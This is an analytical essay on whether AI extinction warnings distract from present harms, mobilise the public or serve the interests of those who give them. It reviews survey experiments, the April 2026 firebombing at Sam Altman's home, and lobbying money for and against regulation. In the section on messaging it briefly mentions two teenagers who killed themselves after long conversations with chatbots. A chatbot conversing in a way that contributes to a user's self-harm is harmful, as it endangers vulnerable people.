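### What the headlines changed

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection on ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

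The researchers assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening paragraphs on one of three topics: existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the writing style would be the same for all three topics.

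Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential headlines differed from those of people who read nothing.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
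| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all of them had been false, three or four would have passed that threshold by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards to compensate.

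The existential headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of catastrophe. The rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. Most ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly, whereas the distraction objection predicts they would fall.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the threshold. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms lower, perhaps because bias looks small next to extinction. But the fall did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every harm instead of one per category. Its results roughly rule out a fall of more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scales. The title's "do not distract" is therefore slightly stronger than the results support, but any distraction of this kind must be small.

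Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were imagining everyone dying. Some may have given both the top score, and others may not have taken the catastrophe literally.

### What a few minutes of reading can't show

The participants answered right after reading five headlines. Someone who sees such headlines every week for three years might react differently, either because the effect builds up or because they stop noticing the headlines.

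Rating scales also let people call every problem serious. They don't show which cause a person would give money to or which problem they would raise with a politician. Hoes and Gilardi collected some measures of such choices in the earlier experiments, including rankings and a petition, but they tested the distraction objection using only the ratings.

The larger gap in the evidence is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show how the warnings affect official agendas, research funding, the choice of experts or the attention of regulators. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Emma Hoes's own summary is suitably limited: in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*,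 she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

To test the claim about institutions, researchers would have to track budgets, hearings and newsroom assignments before and after a wave of warnings. The Swedish count of news articles is a small piece of such evidence, and in it coverage of extinction did not crowd out coverage of short-term risks.

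### A longer dose of doom

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people much more to read. They mainly studied anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were people. Critics suspect such language makes a hostile superintelligence easier to imagine.

Between January and May 2026, researchers recruited Americans online, asked them questions about AI, gave them a packet of three articles to read and then asked more questions. Four of the packets were neutral explanations of either LLMs or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy, and ran to seven or eight pages. Each subject had one version that described the systems in human terms and one that didn't. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the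 other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth packet, called "Doomsday", contained unedited extracts about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The researchers removed people who failed a reading test, which left 815, of whom 97 had read the Doomsday packet.

The human-like wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. The Doomsday packet made a large difference to two of those opinions, leaving readers with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe.

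Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. A change in opinion fitted the data on society roughly 147,000 times better than no change did, and the data on safety testing roughly 37 times better. These figures show how strong the evidence for a change is, but not how much opinions changed.

The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising because loss of control is central to the usual extinction argument. On questions about AI replacing human workers, the data favored no change over a change by a factor of seven. This is a further hint that reading about doom doesn't push other concerns aside, but the questions asked what AI would be able to do and whether people would prefer it, not how worried readers were about lost jobs.

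The Doomsday packet was included only to check that a single session could change opinions at all, so its design is weaker than that of the other packets. The researchers compared its readers' answers before and after reading, but didn't compare them with the answers of people who had read something else. Some readers may have guessed what answer the researchers expected. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after, and always came in the same order, so the questions themselves may explain part of the change in those answers. The result on society is more reliable because the question was the same both times.

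People who read the doomsday warnings also used more human-like language when they described a chatbot conversation in their own words. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.7 and elsewhere describe a factor of 2.9 as weak.

### Which warnings make people want to act?

People can change their opinion of AI without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and wrote the paper to advise campaigns. They accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail.

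A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which was the least. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

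Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. One unpopular message lowered the average for mental health: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

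*From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". But in the detailed results, it ranked last or second-last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method also only compares messages with each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues go beyond their data when they write that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action". The test did not measure action, and Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines do raise concern.

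Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for the poor result:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend themselves by dismissing the message and holding on to their existing beliefs.
- **Underestimating exponential growth.** Something that doubles every year is over 1,000 times bigger after ten years, but most people guess far too low. A story of AI rapidly improving itself therefore feels unrealistic.
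- **Lack of personal connection.** People remember and respond to information that they can relate to their own lives. Most have had a job or known a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and have not tested them on AI. Their results fit the third reason best and count against the first, because mentioning death evidently doesn't put people off if they can picture who might die. The weapons of mass destruction theme also involves death on a huge scale, yet it beat three others. In focus groups on the children theme, people kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, as examples of the worst that could happen.

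*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was real, and that millions of viewers had lived through the Second World War. That is partly convincing, but more than half of Americans in 1983 had been born after the war and knew it from photographs and stories. This suggests that a danger can become vivid without personal experience.

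### Does September 2026 prove them wrong?

Less than a year after the message test, Jacob Coxon's blunt warning that AI could kill everyone reached a huge audience. That reach is consistent with what Trippenbach and colleagues predicted. They expected bold messages to attract attention, but thought that most people would then dismiss the messages and that the attention would not turn into lasting public action.

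The response of politicians and AI companies doesn't settle the matter either. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites decide what happens. That fairly describes an autumn in which chief executives called for a slowdown and the White House accepted voluntary commitments. But Anthropic delayed training a model even though there was no public movement, which counts against their claim that change requires one. It's unclear whether voluntary steps will last without public pressure.

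View counts and polls don't measure whether more people joined campaign groups, gave money or contacted their representatives after the warning, or whether they were still doing so months later. Data on those actions would be better evidence. The clearest public mobilisation over AI in 2026 was against data centres, which supports the advice to begin with concrete harms. The response in September shows that an extinction warning can get attention and move people in power, but it doesn't refute the finding that other messages are better at getting the public to act.

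### Anxiety and violence

A warning that barely affects the average reader may still badly affect a few people, and a survey of thousands could easily miss them. The experiments described above report opinions about AI rather than distress, and the low level of daily worry pollsters found in 2023 doesn't rule out serious anxiety in a small group.

The case commentators cite most often is the attack on Altman's home. The main public record of it is an FBI agent's sworn statement, Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*. It alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owned. The bottle set fire to the top of a gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn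 the building down and kill anyone inside.

Police arrested him there and found kerosene, incendiary devices and a three-part document. According to the FBI agent, the first part said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he must "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. It also listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

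eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that he had also posted online, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." His alias was "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. In an exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, he had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, according to KRDO.

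The Texas man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's San Francisco home faces federal charges over explosives and state charges that include two counts of attempted murder, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson in May, the Associated Press (2026) reported. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he has autism and a history of mental illness, and accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into attempted murder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. At a hearing in July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI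 CEO's SF home* (2026).

Both sides agree that he feared what AI would do to humanity. Ward said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger (Newsday, 2026). They disagree about whether he intended to kill anyone and how far illness explains what he did. The federal prosecutor said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that the defendant meant to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*). It is also unclear whether he acted alone. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

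Some commentators blamed the people who give the warnings. Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Fortune (2026) that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose", even when nobody calls for violence. A commentary in Tech Policy Press likewise argued that fear of the end times can make people do things they otherwise would not. PauseAI, the campaign group that critics most often linked to the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's residence, rejected any responsibility. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the group condemned all violence and said that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages.

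Weiss-Blatt's explanation is plausible. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may think violence is justified, and the document's second part suggests that extinction was on his mind. But one case can't show whether he would have stayed peaceful without the warnings, or whether a person in acute psychosis would have fixated on some other danger instead. Millions of people have heard the same warnings and attacked nobody, so violence is a very rare response, but the warnings may still have played a part in this case.

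Not all violence connected with AI comes from fear of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a local data centre. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Gibson found a note under the doormat reading "No data centers", but police did not give a motive.

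## Who gains from the two claims, and does that discredit them?

People on every side of the argument about AI have something to gain. AI companies may profit if the public thinks their products are all-powerful, and the largest may also profit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Nvidia may sell more chips if customers believe its chips produced an AGI. Campaigners who warn that AI will cause extinction depend on donors, and investors who want light regulation have spent heavily on elections. These motives are good reasons to check what people say, but they don't show that AI is safe or that AGI doesn't exist.

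### Alarm as advertising

A warning of extinction can sound like a boast, because a machine that could kill everyone must be extremely capable. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI, write that powerful companies "hype up the AGI narrative to bolster the value of their companies", but they give no figures to support this.

Anthropic's circumstances fit the suspicion. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader. But Karpf mainly objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

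The warnings have worked badly as advertising. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". The September alarm also led to demands for limits on the companies, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. Some executives may still have expected the alarm to help them and misjudged the public.

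News outlets gain too. A *Guardian* writer reported in 2023 that the newspaper's article on worst-case AI scenarios drew five times as many readers as its article on best cases, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. This gives editors a reason to print warnings of extinction, whoever makes them.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to serve itself instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

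The idea is plausible because the cost of following a rule often doesn't depend on a company's size. A $5 million safety audit would cost 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 25% for one that takes in $20 million.

A year later Sacks made a more specific complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reprints his post. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Sacks accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for the most advanced developers, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A fixed threshold catches more companies as computing gets cheaper, but lawmakers could raise it or exempt small companies.

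New York's RAISE Act already exempts smaller developers. Its safety duties fall on large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that Public First, a political network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting one of the law's co-authors for Congress. Supporting a co-author of a law that exempts smaller developers would be an odd choice if the aim was to burden startups.

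Anthropic's own replies carry less weight because the company is the one accused. Co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Amodei also rejected the charge and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company.

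In September 2026 Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He argued that worried companies should slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability, not government approval, should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Slowing down unilaterally is a fair test of a company's sincerity, and Anthropic partly met it that November. But the threat of later lawsuits can't deter a company from causing extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

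### The donors behind the warnings

Nirit Weiss-Blatt's "AI panic" critique is about philanthropy more than company profits. In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt calculated from published grant data that effective-altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker run by the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funding, and the Center published the one-sentence statement on extinction.

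The later Freethink article names three main funders: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of felonies. Weiss-Blatt argues that reporters seldom mention them. The complaint is fair, because readers who see warnings from several organisations may not realise that the same few people fund them.

Techdirt says that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's funds, which is hard to reconcile with Freethink's report that the institute received more than half a billion dollars in a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. If both were true of its total funding, Musk would have given about $4 billion. The 90% may cover a shorter period.

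The published half-billion total combines effective-altruist funding for research, scholarships and think tanks without a breakdown, so it isn't the cost of a publicity campaign. The money also didn't create the belief, since MIRI was founded 14 years before the period the total covers.

But some of the donors have a financial interest in AI. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that Tallinn had led its first funding round and that Moskovitz had taken part. They could therefore profit from a company whose dangers their charities warn about, though they could also lose money if those charities persuaded governments to stop its work.

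### The money against regulation

The best public records concern money on the other side. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and single national rules that override state laws. It launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million, and Fortune (2025) reported then that it would follow Sacks's approach to regulation.

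Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, lists one donation for the first three months of 2026. On 11 February the management company of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, attributed equally to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The committee's only other income was $225,222 in bank interest. It passed $10 million on to other political committees and ended March with $51.1 million.

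Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* puts the committee's total income by that date at $75.54 million. Over 99% of it came from four people. Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, had given $12.5 million each.

These records don't cover the whole network. Leading the Future told NOTUS (2026) that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the main committee's records show only about $50 million of that. The network includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed.

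Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

| Who gave | To what | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective-altruist organisations | Work on existential risk from AI | About $500 million | 2014–2023 |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million | To March 2026 |
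| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | To March 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | By October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Nonprofit linked to Public First | Millions, not for elections | By October 2026 |

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in a New York Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, a little over half of what Public First spent for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a victory for light regulation.

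Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the election cycle. By the autumn they had become wary of close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's largest spending on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

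Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms. That total includes money from both Anthropic and its opponents. The centre objects that such a small group can drown out everyone else, whichever policy it wants.

Some of the AI industry's richest backers are paying to prevent the kind of regulation that extinction warnings encourage. This spending counts against the simplest version of the advertising theory, in which the whole industry welcomes the warnings because they make AI sound powerful. But the warnings can help one company and hurt another, and an executive can enjoy the publicity while opposing the rules. Brockman warned of existential risk in 2023, welcomed people to the "AGI era" in 2026, and helped fund the campaign for light regulation.

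### How good are the replies?

The warnings are older than the companies, so the companies can't have invented them to sell chatbots. I. J. Good wrote of extermination in 1959, and OpenAI was founded in 2015. The people who worried about AI seem to have influenced the companies. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that the site's ideas had clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. Freethink rightly quotes this as a boast, but it also suggests that some executives held these beliefs before they had products to advertise. Those executives may still exploit a belief they hold sincerely.

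Jacob Coxon has a more personal defence, because he left Anthropic after four months and employees must stay six to own any of their shares. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Forlini thought this protected him from the charge of preaching caution while waiting to get rich. But Coxon still had shares in OpenAI and could gain attention or a new career from his warning. Giving up his Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong.

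Many signatories of the extinction warnings are academics with no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google when he signed the 2023 statement, and Yoshua Bengio is a university professor. Academics can still gain grants, readers and influence. Bareis and colleagues note that the European Commission appointed Bengio to help lead the drafting of its code of practice for AI. But treating influence as a disqualifying interest would stop governments from taking advice from anyone who had given it before.

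### What Nvidia's share price can show

Jensen Huang had an obvious interest in announcing on Sunday 6 September that AGI had arrived. He said GPT-6 Astra was trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting an earlier post that put the number at 300,000. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

Nvidia's shares fell 2% when trading resumed on Tuesday after a public holiday. They should have risen if Huang had persuaded investors that AGI existed and would enrich the company. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, rose 2%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. Nvidia had also fallen 0.3% after Huang made a similar claim in March.

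This test uses three share prices on one day, so it can't separate the effect of Huang's words from that of other news, or show whether the prices would have moved anyway. OpenAI had launched Astra the Thursday before, and the analyst Gil Luria pointed out that the companies whose shares rose were those most dependent on OpenAI. He thought traders were selling Nvidia to buy CoreWeave. Coxon's warning also appeared that Tuesday.

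A fall in Nvidia's share price would be hard to interpret even without other news. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that real AGI could lower the price by raising interest rates. A share is worth what its future profits are worth today, and higher rates reduce that value. For example, $100 due in ten years is worth about $82 today at an interest rate of 2%, and about $39 at 10%.

Halperin prefers to look at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. As a rule of thumb, he says they should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected economic growth. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but Astra added little. He also cites a paper in which Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term government bond yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. That suggests investors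 had expected more from the models.

These prices reflect what investors expect, not what Astra can do. They also don't rule out self-interest on Huang's part, because Nvidia's sales depend on what AI companies believe over years, not on one day's move in its shares.

### Anxiety and religion

Other explanations of the extinction claim don't involve money. One is status anxiety, since people who owe their position to being clever may dread a cleverer machine. Another is the likeness to religion that Thelot described. Freethink printed a remark that the movement isn't a cult, "but it's a religion".

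Bareis and colleagues looked for signs of such conviction in academic writing. They searched two journal databases in September 2024, found 233 publications and kept 81 after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. Some of the 81 treated machine consciousness as a matter of time, with what the reviewers call "almost messianic confidence". Almost none discussed the money, chips or politics that AI depends on, and the reviewers name only one that explicitly examined the interests of the big technology companies.

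The review gives good reason to ask for better arguments, but it doesn't count how many papers were messianic in tone, and tone doesn't show what caused a belief. The reviewers acknowledge that their databases missed critics who publish elsewhere. They are also careless about what different people want, listing Marc Andreessen among those spreading alarmist claims although he has given $25 million to a committee that opposes strict regulation.

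Koçak and colleagues provide some evidence against a purely cultural explanation. Only 11% of the root disagreements about existential risk were over values, although values made up about 17% of the premises. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. If the two sides were divided mainly by temperament or faith, we might expect them to argue more about what is good or bad.

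The study can't rule out hidden motives, because it covers what guests said on one podcast and makes no claim about why they said it. For example, an anxious person could give an entirely technical argument. Disbelief also has psychological explanations, since few people want to think that they and their children may be killed.

### When a motive matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. An umbrella seller has a motive to forecast rain, but it may still rain, so the sensible response is to check another forecast. If motives could refute claims, they would prove AI both safe and dangerous, because Anthropic has an interest in regulation and Andreessen has an interest in avoiding it.

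Weiss-Blatt comes close to this mistake in Freethink, calling the extinction scenarios "riddled with holes" but adding that "the validity of the claims hardly matters". The article has better advice for journalists, which is to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. A reporter can use the answers to decide where to look for errors, but still has to find them.

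Motive matters much more when people have to take someone's word. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AI executives privately fear extinction, and that an honest insider would report this fear 90% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. Hearing the report should raise your estimate to about 69%. If half of all insiders would report the fear whether or not it existed, because doing so benefits them, your estimate should rise to only about 30%. If all of them would, it should stay at 20%. A motive can therefore make testimony worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the testimony evidence that the fear is absent.

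The two claims need different amounts of trust. ARC Prize tested whether Astra can master an unfamiliar game, so nobody has to rely on Huang for the answer. Anyone can also examine the premises of the argument that a misaligned AI would seek power, regardless of who makes it. But the public can't check what Coxon heard executives say in private, or the internal evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. In those cases, it is right to ask who owns shares and who pays whom. If Coxon had released documents, as Forlini wanted, his shares would matter much less.
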